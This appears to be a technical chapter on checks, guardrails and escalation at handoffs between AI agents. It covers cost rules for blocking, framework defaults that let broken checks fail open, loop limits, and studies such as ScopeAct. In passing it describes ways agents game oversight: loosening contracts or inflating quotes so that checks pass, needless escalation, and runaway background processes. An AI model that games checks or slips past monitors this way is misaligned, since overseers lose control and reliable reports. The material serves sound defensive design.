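The first version of the paper stated that intervention improved results in all six workflows, by 2.9% to 26.5%. An audit after publication found that three of the six scoring programs gave full marks for any early halt, so a false halt counted as a prevented defect. Elina withdrew the claim and published two new comparisons with off mode, which appear in the last two columns.

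| Workflow | Agents | Trials | Halts | False halts | Score change, confirmed halts only (pairs kept) | Score change, unattributed halts count as failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales, lead to invoice | 6 | 75 | 20 | 8 | +29.1% (17 of 25) | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 10 | 75 | 22 | 17 | +11.1% (9 of 25) | −60.8% |
| Software development | 12 | 75 | 7 | 3 | +0.8% (19 of 25) | −23.1% |
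| Enterprise process discovery | 12 | 90 | 5 | 0 | +7.7% (30 of 30) | +7.7% |
| E-commerce agency | 15 | 135 | 18 | 1 | +10.6% (44 of 45) | +8.3% |
| Health insurance claims | 10 | 72 | 22 | 6 | +19.1% (16 of 24) | −21.1% |

The comparison of confirmed halts pairs each intervene run with the off run that had the same defect and random seed. It keeps a pair only if the intervene run finished or stopped on a confirmed defect. This excludes most of the runs in which Maat did harm, so the comparison shows roughly what blocking achieves when the validator is right. The final column counts any halt that the scoring program could not trace to a confirmed defect as failed work. By that measure, four of the six workflows did worse with Maat than without it.

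That column is a lower bound and is probably too harsh. It counts 39 halts as failures, while Elina judged only 35 to be false. In software development it counts six, while Elina found only three. It is also calculated as if nobody restarts the work after a false halt.

In the pairs kept, the cost of model calls fell by 17% to 53% in four workflows, because later agents do not run after a halt. Such savings are weak evidence that a check is useful, since false halts also save money, but only by stopping correct work. In the first version, false halts produced much of the saving in hospital triage and business sales.

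Elina's published comparison leaves out warn mode, so it can show how blocking compares with no checks, but not with advisory checks. The warn runs would be especially informative because they continue after a finding, and so could show how often a flagged defect damages the final result.

Elina's company owns Maat and keeps its engine proprietary, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the engine's decisions. To the author's credit, the damaging audit comes from the same source as the original claim. The company has since fixed the faults and tested the fixes on saved outputs, but has not published new live runs.

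### When blocking pays

The earlier calculation for whether a check is worth having ignored false halts. Suppose now that the check exists and runs on every handoff, and the only choice is between blocking and recording. Six quantities matter:

- q is the defect rate, the share of handoffs that have the defect.
- r is the recall, the share of defective handoffs that the check catches.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct handoffs that fail the check.
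- L is the loss from a defect that passes.
- E is the cost of a true halt, including the delay and the repair.
- H is the cost of a false halt.

To begin with, assume that a warning prevents no loss and costs nothing. Each handoff then has one of these costs:

| Handoff | How often | Cost if the check blocks | Cost if the check only records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, caught | q·r | E | L |
| Defective, missed | q·(1−r) | L | L |
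| Correct, false alarm | (1−q)·f | H | 0 |
| Correct, passed | (1−q)·(1−f) | 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows are the same under both policies and cancel out. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

q·r·(L−E) > (1−q)·f·H.

In an invented example, a check has q = 0.02, r = 0.9 and f = 0.03, and a halt of either kind costs €60 of someone's time. If a defect that passes costs €4,000, the left side is 0.02 × 0.9 × 3,940 = €70.92 per handoff and the right side is 0.98 × 0.03 × 60 = €1.76, so blocking saves about €69 per handoff. If the defect costs only €100, the left side falls to 0.02 × 0.9 × 40 = €0.72, and blocking loses about €1.04 per handoff. The two sides are equal when the defect costs €158.

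In both cases, most halts are false. Out of 1,000 handoffs, the check correctly stops 18 and wrongly stops about 29. A high share of false halts therefore isn't enough to show that a check is bad, although it will annoy the people who handle them.

The rule can also be written as a ratio, which is easier to use because it needs only a count of halts:

true halts ÷ false halts > H ÷ (L−E).

In the radiology study, 191 of 595 blocks were justified when rules and a model checker worked together, so there were 2.1 unjustified blocks for each justified one. Blocking would be worthwhile there if L−E were more than 2.1 times H. In practice, L−E would have to be higher still, because a serious error sometimes remained after a justified block.

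H and L also help explain Elina's scores. In the insurance workflow, runs without Maat averaged 5.92 out of 7 points under the corrected scoring, a loss of only about one point. When an unattributed halt counts as failed work, the run loses all seven points. With H that much larger than L, even a fairly accurate validator looks harmful. An insurer might value the two errors very differently, since a false halt delays a claim while a wrong payout may be hard to recover.

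How often a failed check reflects a real defect depends on the agents as well as on the check. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, the share of blocks that were justified ranged from 11% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 73% with Gemma-4-31B, a small open model. One likely reason is that the stronger model made fewer errors for the rules to catch. If so, a blocking check that is worthwhile today could stop being worthwhile after a model upgrade, even if the check stays the same.

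The loss from a false halt, H, also varies. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested a shield that refuses forbidden tool calls. It refused 2.4 calls per episode under attack and 4.6 per harmless episode, so it disrupted harmless work more. But the agent could often plan around a refused call, in which case H may be only a few seconds of computing.

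False alarms add up across the checks in a workflow, as they can across VeriMAP's many checks on one program. Ten independent blocking checks, each with a 3% false-alarm rate, would halt about 26% of fault-free runs (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). The share would be lower if the same runs tended to trigger several checks. A figure of this size is realistic, since *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites earlier work in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. If someone resolves each false alarm for €60 and the run continues, the ten checks cost an average of €18 per fault-free run.

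**When warnings do prevent losses.** The rule so far assumes that an advisory check achieves nothing. Let w be the share of true warnings that somebody acts on in time, at the same cost E as a halt. If false warnings are still free, blocking pays when

(1−w)·q·r·(L−E) > (1−q)·f·H.

This changes very little for the €4,000 defect, because blocking is cheaper unless people act on more than 97.5% of true warnings. It matters more for moderate losses. If the defect costs €200 and warnings have no effect, the left side is €2.52 and blocking is cheaper. If people act on half the warnings, the left side falls to €1.26 and the advisory check is cheaper.

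False warnings also take time, because someone has to read them to find out they are false. If people stopped the work for a share w of all warnings, true or false, the factor (1−w) would appear on both sides and cancel out, leaving the original rule. An advisory check has an advantage only when looking into a warning is less disruptive than a halt, for instance because the work can continue in the meantime.

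### Rules that should not depend on the price

A cost rule is a poor fit for actions that a law or contract forbids outright. In Besanson's example, an action usually brings a gain G, but with probability ε it violates the prohibition and incurs a penalty M instead. The expected result is (1−ε)·G − ε·M, which is positive whenever ε is below G ÷ (G+M). With a gain of €100 and a penalty of €1 million, it is positive if the chance of a violation is below about 1 in 10,000. A higher penalty lowers this threshold, but with any finite penalty the cost rule still allows the action when a violation is unlikely enough.

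Besanson therefore treats such rules as *hard constraints*, which no gain can outweigh. *Soft constraints* may be broken at a cost, and *escalation constraints* hand the decision to a human. Each type has its own place in the agent's work:

| Constraint | When the system checks it | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Before the action, or during it if the output arrives gradually | Block or abort |
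| Soft | During or after the action | Log, slow the agent down, or count the violation against its objective |
| Escalation | Before the action if the request alone reveals the problem, otherwise after it | Suspend and wait for a ruling |

The Pre-Action Gate checks an action before dispatch, and the Post-Action Auditor checks it afterwards. The auditor cannot undo a finished action, but it can prevent the next one. In a purchasing system, the gate would block an order from a banned supplier. The auditor would detect that this week's orders have gone over a spending target and slow further orders. Besanson's rule is to check at the earliest point where the system can decide the question, so a hard constraint should never be left to the auditor if the gate can check it.

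Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. When the conditions were exact, the system carried out no action that broke a hard constraint. Slowing the agent down after an overrun reduced spending over the soft limit by 89.5%, compared with a baseline that expressed the rules as code but lacked this response. Besanson attributes the gain to the choice of response rather than to SARC itself. In runs with deliberately faulty checks, violations of hard constraints rose with the checks' error rate.

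A check that enforces a hard constraint can also stop correct work, and these false halts cost money. If a check on a legal prohibition causes too many of them, the designer has to repair the check or add a quick human review, because making it advisory would let violations through.

### How current tools express the choice

Tools for building agents all offer some form of blocking, but their defaults are often weaker than a developer might assume. When the check itself breaks, for example because a script crashes, a system can either refuse the action or let it proceed. A system *fails closed* if it refuses the action when a check fails or cannot be completed.

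In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a check is called a guardrail, and a guardrail that detects a violation triggers a "tripwire" that halts the run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guardrail on the user's input runs in parallel with the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have used tokens or caused side effects by running tools before the tripwire halts the run. Setting `runInParallel: false` makes the agent wait for the check to finish.

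Where guardrails run matters even more for handoffs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* states that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, so neither runs for a pricing agent in the middle of a workflow. Tool guardrails run on every call to an ordinary function tool, and can allow the call, replace it with a message or halt the run. But according to a May 2026 version of the documentation, they don't apply to the handoff call itself, and an agent offered as a tool has no direct setting for them. OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, which for the quote would be the function that sends the email.

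OpenAI also has a separate Guardrails library. As of October 2025, its tripwires blocked by default, but a developer could suppress them and handle violations in the application, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*. If a guardrail itself failed to run, the system by default reported that no tripwire had gone off and continued. A strict setting raised an error instead. OpenAI called the default "fail-safe mode", which is confusing because a broken check lets everything through.

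In CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, a guardrail belongs to a task and runs before the result goes to the next task, which makes it very close to a postcondition. According to CrewAI's *Tasks*, a guardrail can be a Python function or a sentence in plain language. The function returns either true with the result or false with an error message, which goes back to the agent for another attempt, up to three times by default. The function can also correct the result and pass it on. To make a check advisory, a developer can have the function log the failure and return true. A plain-language guardrail uses the agent's own model as the grader, so it may miss the same errors the agent does.

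**Claude Code.** Anthropic's coding agent runs *hooks*, which are usually small programs that start at set points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists what happens at each point if a hook ends with exit code 2, the signal for blocking. These are the points closest to a delegation boundary:

| Event | When the hook runs | Effect of exit code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `TaskCreated` | During the creation of a task | Cancels the new task |
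| `SubagentStart` | At the start of a sub-agent | Shows the user a message, but the sub-agent proceeds |
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call | Blocks the call |
| `PostToolUse` | After a successful tool call | Shows the agent a message, but the tool has already run |
| `SubagentStop` | When a sub-agent finishes | Makes the sub-agent keep working |
| `TaskCompleted` | Before a task counts as complete | Keeps the task open |

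This matches Besanson's division well. A `PreToolUse` hook can act as a gate, while a `PostToolUse` hook can only report. A `SubagentStart` hook cannot block, so a sub-agent's precondition has to be checked earlier.

In Claude Code, a hook that exits with code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, does not normally block the action. A hook that crashes, times out or has a mistyped path also lets the action proceed by default. Developers can make the hook fail closed by setting `onFailure: "block"`, but this has no effect on `SubagentStop` and `TaskCompleted`. Blocking at those points sends the agent back to work, and Anthropic says it made the exception because the agent cannot repair a hook that won't run. A broken postcondition check at either point therefore passes every result, and the developer needs another way to detect that it is broken.

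DSPy, a library for writing programs that call language models, used to let developers choose whether a failed check stopped the program. Its `Assert` and `Suggest` commands both made the model try again with an error message when a condition failed. If the condition kept failing, `Assert` stopped the program, while `Suggest` logged the failure and continued. Since version 2.6, DSPy has replaced these commands with `BestOfN` and `Refine`, which make several attempts, score each one and aim for a threshold. If no attempt reaches the threshold, they normally return the best one, so a developer who needs a hard stop has to add it separately.

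### Starting with warnings

Elina recommends running a new contract in warn mode first, to show the organisation what the validator would have stopped. This would probably have exposed most of Maat's false halts before they interrupted any work. A person can also read each finding and count how many were true, which provides the numbers for the cost rule.

This is slow when defects are rare. At the rates in the example above, 500 handoffs would produce only about 9 true findings and 15 false ones. Warn mode also lets the defects through, so it is unsuitable for a hard constraint on live work. A team can try such a check on saved outputs or in a test environment, or have a person approve each action until the check has proved reliable.

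A check that never fails may be broken. Elina lists several reasons, besides a correct handoff, why a check might not fail: the defect may never have occurred, an earlier check may have stopped the run, the agent may have corrected itself, or the rule may be reading the wrong field. A tester can find out whether the rule is broken by planting a known defect. For POST-3, the tester could submit a quote for an item that is certainly out of stock and confirm that the check fails.

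The team can then choose a response for each check separately, and also decide what happens if the check itself breaks:

```yaml
# Constructed example
POST-2:                     # discount limit
  on_failure: stop
  if_check_breaks: stop
POST-3:                     # stock
  on_failure: stop
  if_check_breaks: stop
POST-4:                     # covering letter under 300 words
  on_failure: log
  if_check_breaks: continue
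```

Deterministic checks add very little delay, however the team responds to a failure. According to Besanson, most simple local checks take microseconds to a few milliseconds, compared with tens of seconds for a call to a strong model. Delay becomes a serious argument against blocking when a model does the checking.

After the switch to blocking, someone has to keep counting the false halts. Song tracks an *avoidable-abstention rate*, the share of runs in which an agent refused or escalated although it had the evidence and the authority to act. A limit on this rate prevents a team from meeting its safety targets by stopping everything. Song also requires new tests whenever the model changes, which is a good time to recalculate the cost rule, since a new model can have a different defect rate.

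## Escalation to the parent agent

When a blocking check stops a handoff, someone has to decide what happens to the task. *Escalation* means passing the failed check, with its evidence, to the parent agent or to a human who has the authority to decide. Song reserves the word for decisions that go to an accountable human. But the parent can often settle the matter in seconds, so it usually makes sense to try it first.

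Several other responses are easy to confuse with escalation:

| Response | What happens | In the pricing example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The same agent repeats a step unchanged | The pricing agent queries the price list again after a timeout |
| Repair | The same agent corrects a result that failed a check | It replaces the €6,000 price with a permitted one |
| Abstention | The agent withholds a conclusion and names the missing evidence | It reports that it can't quote because one item has no list price |
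| Clarification | The agent asks the caller to resolve an ambiguity in the request | It asks whether the €10,000 includes tax |
| Replanning | The parent divides the work differently | The orchestrator gets a delivery date before it asks for a quote |
| Escalation | The decision moves to the parent or a human | The orchestrator decides what to do about the missing item |

Song separates abstention, clarification and escalation because a combined log doesn't show whether the problem was the evidence, the request or the risk. Abstention isn't always a failure, because a contract can accept "unable to quote" as a normal result.

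### From a failed check to a decision

A workable procedure has six steps:

1. The validator classifies the failure as a failed precondition, a failed postcondition, an exceeded limit or a check that could not run.
2. It determines who can fix the problem. A failed precondition usually returns to the parent, which under Meyer's rule of blame had to guarantee it. A failed postcondition goes first to the sub-agent. A broken check goes to whoever maintains the validator, because neither agent can repair it.
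3. It attaches the failed rule, the expected and actual values, the evidence, the attempts already used and any side effects that have already happened.
4. The sub-agent may repair the result a fixed number of times. It should escalate early if it lacks the access or information for a repair.
5. The parent then re-delegates the task, rewrites the contract, stops the work or calls a human.
6. Any new result goes through all the checks again, including those it passed before.

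In the pricing example, the pricing agent could fix the breach of the discount limit itself, but its second quote then failed POST-3, the stock check. The agent could correct the stock field, but it also needs a new delivery date, and it has no access to the supplier. Another attempt would probably produce a guess, so the failure goes to the orchestrator:

```yaml
# Constructed example
escalation:
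  task: quote-order
  failed_check: POST-3
  expected: all_in_stock = false
  actual: all_in_stock = true
  evidence: stock-system/5530, item B-04, 0 units
  attempts: 2 of 3
  side_effects: none
  cannot_fix: no access to supplier delivery dates
  decision_owner: orchestrator
```

The orchestrator can ask the stock agent for a date and then request a new quote. If the supplier can't give a date, the orchestrator can end the task or ask a sales manager whether to offer the customer a split delivery. It shouldn't delete POST-3 to let the quote through.

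In Wang and colleagues' method for testing agentic services, each condition on a proposed action passes, fails or is unknown, and the system combines the results into one of four decisions. If any condition fails, the decision is *deny*. If none fails but an unknown condition needs a ruling from someone with authority, the decision is *escalate*. If the system can resolve the unknown by waiting, the decision is *hold*, with a deadline and a rule for what happens when it expires. The decision is *allow* only if every condition passes.

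In this design, an approval changes the record of what the agent may do, and the system then checks the original action again rather than releasing it directly. Suppose a customer's credit limit changes at three o'clock and the sales manager approves a split delivery at four. A system that resumed the old request would miss the new limit.

### Limits that make escalation end

Agents can send a task back and forth indefinitely. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, reports that agents started background processes with no condition for ending them and held conversations that kept consuming resources.

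Most frameworks let developers limit turns or iterations, but developers may leave the limit out or put it in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat model calls, tool calls or handoffs without an effective limit. Their analyser reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. That is under 1% of the projects, but the analyser looks only for loops visible in the code, so it doesn't cover agents that keep talking without making progress for other reasons.

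One confirmed case shows how a limit can fail to stop a loop. A program repeatedly called a model, ran the web search specified in the model's output and added the result to the message history. Its `break` command ended only the inner loop over the requested tools, so the outer loop continued for as long as the model generated search requests. Hou and colleagues conclude that a limit has to cover the whole path that repeats. For escalation, this path includes the repair, the return to the parent and the new delegation.

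Limiting attempts separately at each level isn't enough, because the limits multiply. If three levels of agents each allow three attempts, a failing task at the bottom may run 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. Song's handoff schema adds a hop count, the number of delegations allowed, to its timeout and failure branch so that the limits hold across the whole tree of delegations.

A shared budget makes it possible to prove that the process ends. Let B be the total number of attempts allowed for the task, and let D be the number of levels from the lowest sub-agent up to a human. Every repair, re-delegation or clarifying question uses one attempt, and every escalation moves the task up one level. At most D escalations can occur before the first attempt and after each later one, so the process ends after at most

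B attempts and (B + 1) × D escalations.

A budget of six attempts with two levels of escalation allows six attempts and 14 escalations. The proof requires a rewritten contract to inherit the remaining budget. If each new contract started again with the full budget B, the parent could keep the loop going by rewriting the contract. Clarifying questions must also count against the budget, or two agents could question each other forever. The task also needs a time limit, because a single attempt may hang.

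Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem in markets where agents bid for work. A task may pass repeatedly between barely qualified agents, and one failure may set off a series of reassignments. They suggest a waiting period before a task is offered again and higher fees for frequent re-delegation. Inside a single company, the orchestrator could exclude an agent that has already failed the same check on the same task.

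### Retries and duplicate effects

Suppose the orchestrator asks an email service to send the approved quote, and the connection fails before the service replies. The customer may or may not have received the email. Wang and colleagues mark such an action *unknown* until the system has evidence of what happened, and they rule out blind retries when an agent's information is out of date.

An *idempotency key* makes this kind of retry safe. It is an identifier for the intended effect, such as `order-118/quote-v3`. The email service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of sending another email. The control layer should create the key once and reuse it for every attempt, because a retry with a new key could send a duplicate. A corrected quote needs a new key, or the service won't send it. If the service doesn't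 support keys, the orchestrator has to check the sent mail before retrying.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the run's state. It matters most when a human has to decide, since the answer may take hours. In Song's design, the control layer saves the run and halts before the side effect, and the run resumes from that point after the decision. Without a checkpoint, the system would have to repeat earlier steps, including calls that may have changed something. The saved state can be out of date when the run resumes, which is another reason for the fresh check that Wang and colleagues require.

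These limits apply to one task at a time, so they don't detect a fault that affects many tasks. If the stock system goes down while 500 orders are waiting, each allowed three attempts, the agents will make 1,500 useless calls and send 500 escalations. A *circuit breaker* counts failures across tasks. After, say, five consecutive failed calls to the stock system, it stops calls to that system, holds the waiting orders and sends one escalation about the system. Ten minutes later it lets one call through, and normal work resumes if that call succeeds.

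A circuit breaker can monitor a check in the same way. In Elina's study, one leftover setting caused most of Maat's false halts, a pattern that is easier to see across runs than within one. For a check on a hard constraint, the breaker should stop the affected work and alert an engineer. If it switched off the check instead, a burst of real violations would disable the protection against them.

### ScopeAct: a sub-agent that hands back control

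Zhang (2026), in *ScopeAct*, measured how much an escalation path contributes in a system that operates Android phone apps. The parent, a large model called GPT-6.1 Sol, divides the user's task into subgoals, each with a completion condition such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed". The sub-agent is a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna. At each step, it receives a list of possible actions from a program and either chooses one or returns one of two signals.

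DONE means the subgoal is complete. The program accepts this signal only after its own checks, such as whether the sub-agent has entered the required text. BREAK means the sub-agent can't proceed reliably. The program can also interrupt the sub-agent if the same screens keep appearing, progress stalls or a target is blocked, and always does so after 12 actions on one subgoal.

BREAK and the automatic interruptions both lead to a step called Rescue, in which the parent examines the screen, the history and the reason for the interruption. It can then revise the subgoal, replan the later ones or add a missing action to the list. Once the sub-agent has completed all the subgoals, the parent checks the work against the user's original instruction, in a step called Review, and may delegate more.

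Zhang tested ScopeAct on AndroidWorld, a benchmark with 116 types of task, in three variations each. With up to 30 minutes and 100 actions per task, ScopeAct succeeded on 96.3% of tasks, and the best of ten other systems succeeded on 92.8%. Under the benchmark's official limits, with a median of 12 actions, ScopeAct succeeded on 81.0%, and the next-best system on 79.3%. The test with looser limits also used a corrected scoring program, but the corrections don't explain ScopeAct's lead, since they added six successes for ScopeAct and twelve for the next-best system.

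Zhang then removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Success, generous limits | Success, official limits | Model cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.3% | 81.0% | $0.104 | 98 s |
| No Rescue | 60.3% | 58.0% | $0.045 | 57 s |
| No Review | 74.4% | 64.7% | $0.060 | 75 s |
| No automatic interruptions | 95.1% | 77.3% | $0.110 | 104 s |
| No delegation | 79.9% | 72.4% | $0.600 | 146 s |

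Removing Rescue had the largest effect, but in that version the task ended at the first interruption, which happened in 150 of 348 runs. The comparison is therefore between returning to the parent and giving up, and it doesn't show whether returning to the parent works better than letting the sub-agent try again.

The version without Review did worse partly because it couldn't submit answers to questions. Zhang therefore also compared 254 runs that required no answer and in which this version had completed all its subgoals. It succeeded in 77.2% of them, so in more than a fifth the task was not done even though the sub-agent had finished every subgoal. The full system succeeded on 98.8% of the same tasks.

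In the version without delegation, the large model chose every action itself, which cost almost six times as much. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of delegation, because this version had a low success rate, while another system that used the same model alone reached 88.8%.

The automatic interruptions seem to matter least. The sub-agent's BREAK signal triggered 296 of the 414 Rescue calls, and the program triggered the other 118. With generous limits, removing the interruptions lowered success by 1.2 percentage points, about as much as results varied between the three sets of tasks. The small effect probably depends on how readily the sub-agent gives up control. When Zhang replaced Luna with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, BREAK signals fell from 0.85 to 0.02 per task, and success under the official limits fell to 57.8%. With a sub-agent like that, an outside limit is almost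 the only way to return control to the parent, so the limit is worth keeping when a designer doesn't yet know how a new model behaves.

### When the parent wrote the wrong contract

Escalation to the parent depends on the parent being able to recognise the problem. Suppose the customer's agreement guarantees a 12% discount, but the orchestrator misreads it and writes a maximum of 10% into the contract. The pricing agent, which can read the agreement, correctly quotes €8,800. The quote fails POST-2 because the lowest price the contract permits is €9,000.

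The failure goes first to the pricing agent, which can make all the checks pass by raising the quote to €9,000, but the customer then pays €200 too much. If the agent keeps its original quote, the failure goes to the orchestrator, which made the mistake.

An error in the other direction would cause no escalation. If the orchestrator had written 40% instead of 12%, a quote of €6,000 would pass. Escalation can therefore expose a contract that is too strict or impossible to fulfil, but catching one that is too loose requires checking it against its source before the work begins.

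A sub-agent may not object to a contract that is too strict. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with the *authority gradient* in aviation, where a large difference in rank can keep a junior crew member from voicing a concern. They expect models to be similarly reluctant, because training inclines them to agree and to follow instructions. A contract can make objections easier by listing "contract disputed" among its acceptable outcomes. The pricing agent would then return the disputed value with the clause of the agreement that contradicts it, instead of having to choose between a wrong price and a failed check.

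The orchestrator can now correct the discount limit from 10% to 12%. But if it can change the limit freely, it can also raise it to 40% so that a bad quote passes. In the log, both cases look like a failed check followed by a new contract and a pass. Under Song's rule, software that improves agents automatically may not change the criteria used to score it. The same principle suits orchestrators. A parent could tighten a contract on its own but would need confirmation from an independent source to loosen one. Here, the validator could read the discount from the customer database. If the agreement exists only as prose, a person or a different model would have to read the clause.

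To find where the fault lies, Song's method compares a failed run with both the contract and the library of test situations. If the contract covers the case and the agent still failed, engineers look for a defect in the agent or a gap in its knowledge sources. If the contract is ambiguous or has no rule for the case, the finding goes to the contract's owner, and rewriting the sub-agent's prompt would be the wrong repair. Wang and colleagues also distinguish faults in the contract from faults in the agent, its authority, its environment and the evaluator.

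If three pricing agents independently fail by returning €8,800, the contract is more likely to be wrong than any one of the agents. The evidence is weaker if all three run on the same model, since they may share a misreading. Neither Song nor Tomašev and colleagues measure how often parents write wrong contracts, so it isn't clear how much of this machinery a typical system needs.

### When another agent or a human should decide

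The parent should not be the judge if it lacks the authority for the decision or if the dispute is about its own contract. Tomašev and colleagues list many events that should make a parent reconsider a delegation, and they base the response on whether the failure can be undone. The system may automatically reassign a reversible task, but it must stop or call a human if the task is critical and irreversible. For example, a draft quote with a wrong price can go to another agent, but a payment to the wrong account needs a person.

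A different agent can help when the parent lacks knowledge rather than authority. For example, the stock agent can supply a delivery date but can't approve a discount outside the agreement, however capable its model is.

So far, an outside check has triggered the escalation. An agent could also escalate because it is unsure of its answer, which would cover errors that no check detects. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple rule for this. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, W the cost of a wrong action and E the cost of asking a human. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, so the agent should escalate when

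p < 1 − E ÷ W.

If asking a person costs €60 and an error costs €4,000, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 98.5% sure. If an error costs €240, 75% is enough.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and found the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. Two other models escalated so readily that the fitted threshold was above 100%. The models also misjudged their own accuracy, overestimating it more often than underestimating it.

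When the researchers told the models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation and gave them more room to reason, the share of correct decisions about whether to escalate rose from 64.7% to 87.1% for GPT-5-mini and from 62.0% to 78.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B decided correctly in almost every case, but only when it received the accuracy as an input. Without that figure, it made up an estimate, and its score fell to about 84%. The models have since been superseded, but the result suggests that getting a reliable value of p is harder than doing the arithmetic.

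*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. In its design, a weaker model updates its estimated chance of success as it works and hands over to a stronger model when handing over has the higher expected value. The paper's mathematical guarantee depends on how well these estimates match the real success rate.

An agent's doubts are therefore a useful reason to escalate, but its confidence shouldn't cancel a failed check. A customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) similarly uses signals from the conversation to propose a transfer to a human, then applies a fixed policy to decide whether to make the transfer, based on counts of earlier clarifications and requests for a person.

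### When there are too many escalations to review

Escalating to a human helps only if that person has time to understand the case. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that approval can become a formality even when everyone follows the rules. Their main example is software development in which agents write code, automated tests check it, and a person approves each change.

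They distinguish authority from capacity. A reviewer has authority if the organisation recognises their right to decide, and capacity if the time available is enough for them to establish what the change does and how it might fail. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision takes effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

Companies can run more agents in parallel, so the number of decisions that need approval each day can grow very quickly. The number that reviewers can properly understand grows at best in line with the number of reviewers. An approval can reflect real understanding as long as the decisions stay within that capacity. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once the decisions exceed it by enough, reviewers no longer have the minimum time needed for any of them. They approve because the tests pass, and the log doesn't show that anything has changed.

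They also argue that adding automated tests makes this worse. A passing test result takes less time to read than the code, so reviewers under pressure rely on the results and look at the code less often. Over time, the organisation comes to expect this kind of review, and the real capacity H falls.

The argument is conceptual, with no measurements, and it rests on three assumptions that a company can change: every decision needs individual approval, nobody is responsible for decisions as a group, and the organisation values speed over careful review. The sudden collapse is also less certain than the general decline, because a reviewer with too many cases could study the ten riskiest properly and neglect the rest. That review would be poor but still have some value.

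The claim about automated tests holds if a person must still approve everything that passes. In a delegation contract, the checks can instead determine which cases reach a person, which reduces G. The check in the earlier cost example stopped about 47 of every 1,000 handoffs. At 1,000 handoffs a day, one reviewer working eight hours would have about ten minutes for each stopped handoff. At 5,000 a day, the reviewer would have about two minutes for each, or ten if the agents resolved four out of five failures themselves. However, nobody reviews the handoffs that pass, so any defect the checks miss goes through.

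Song's proposal addresses the same problem from the agent's side. It assigns every run to one of five classes: prohibited action, incorrect conclusion, avoidable abstention (a needless refusal or escalation), appropriate abstention or correct resolution. It caps avoidable abstentions, allows no prohibited actions in the release tests, and takes the capacity of the human review queue into account.

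Song illustrates this with invented figures for an agent that moderates product reviews. The existing version escalates 10 of 20 cases that it could have decided itself. A new prompt reduces this to 3 but also publishes three reviews that contain personal data, so it fails the release tests even though its overall score is higher. A further revision escalates 2 of the 20 and publishes no personal data. If the tests had only limited prohibited actions, the existing version would have passed despite its needless escalations.

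Enforcing the cap uses the same scarce time, because someone has to examine an escalation to find out whether it was avoidable. A team can reduce this work by examining a random sample. The cap also doesn't limit justified escalations. If a supplier's database fails and 500 orders lack a delivery date, every escalation may be appropriate and the queue will still overflow, so the queue needs a separate limit.

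*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) can measure whether an agent asks too many questions or too few before it goes into use. Its tasks contain hidden obstacles that the agent can resolve only by asking a simulated human. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that address a real obstacle and the share of obstacles the agent asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions to uncover three obstacles finds all of them, but only 6% of its questions are useful, so it scores about 11%.

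If the volume still exceeds the reviewers' capacity, Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. The company can limit the number of decisions its agents produce, make someone responsible for whole batches, or let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation. For routine quotes, a sales manager could be responsible for all of a week's quotes and read a sample. Sampling would suit irreversible payments less well, because it may find an error only after the money has gone. For those payments, the orchestrator should take on new work only as fast as reviewers can clear the queue, and a request not answered by its deadline should count as refused.

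## What contracts guarantee across a chain of agents

Suppose an order passes through ten handoffs, and each one succeeds in 99% of runs. If the failures are independent, all ten succeed in 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4% of runs. If they aren't, the figure is still at least 90%, because ten failure rates of 1% can affect at most 10% of runs. It is exactly 90% if no two failures occur in the same run, and 99% if the failures always occur together. When every step has to succeed, more runs therefore succeed if failures cluster. The range is narrow only because failures are rare. If each handoff succeeds in 90% of runs, all ten succeed in 34.9% of runs when failures are independent, but the figure could be as low as zero when they aren't.

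A team can multiply the handoffs' success rates to get the chain's exact success rate if it measures each rate in the running chain and counts only the runs in which every earlier handoff succeeded. This holds even if the handoffs' outcomes depend on each other. Rates from separate tests are less reliable, because an agent that passes 99% of tests on hand-written inputs may do worse on another agent's output.

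A perfect blocking check at each handoff turns the 9.6% of runs that would give wrong results into halts, but only repairs can raise the 90.4% success rate. If the sub-agent gets one more attempt, also with a 99% chance of success, each handoff succeeds in 99.99% of runs and the whole chain in 99.9%. With the same retry but a check that catches only 80% of errors, the chain delivers a correct result in about 97.9% of runs and an unnoticed error in about 2%. These figures assume that the second attempt is independent of the first, which is doubtful when the same model repeats the same task.

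### Assumptions and guarantees

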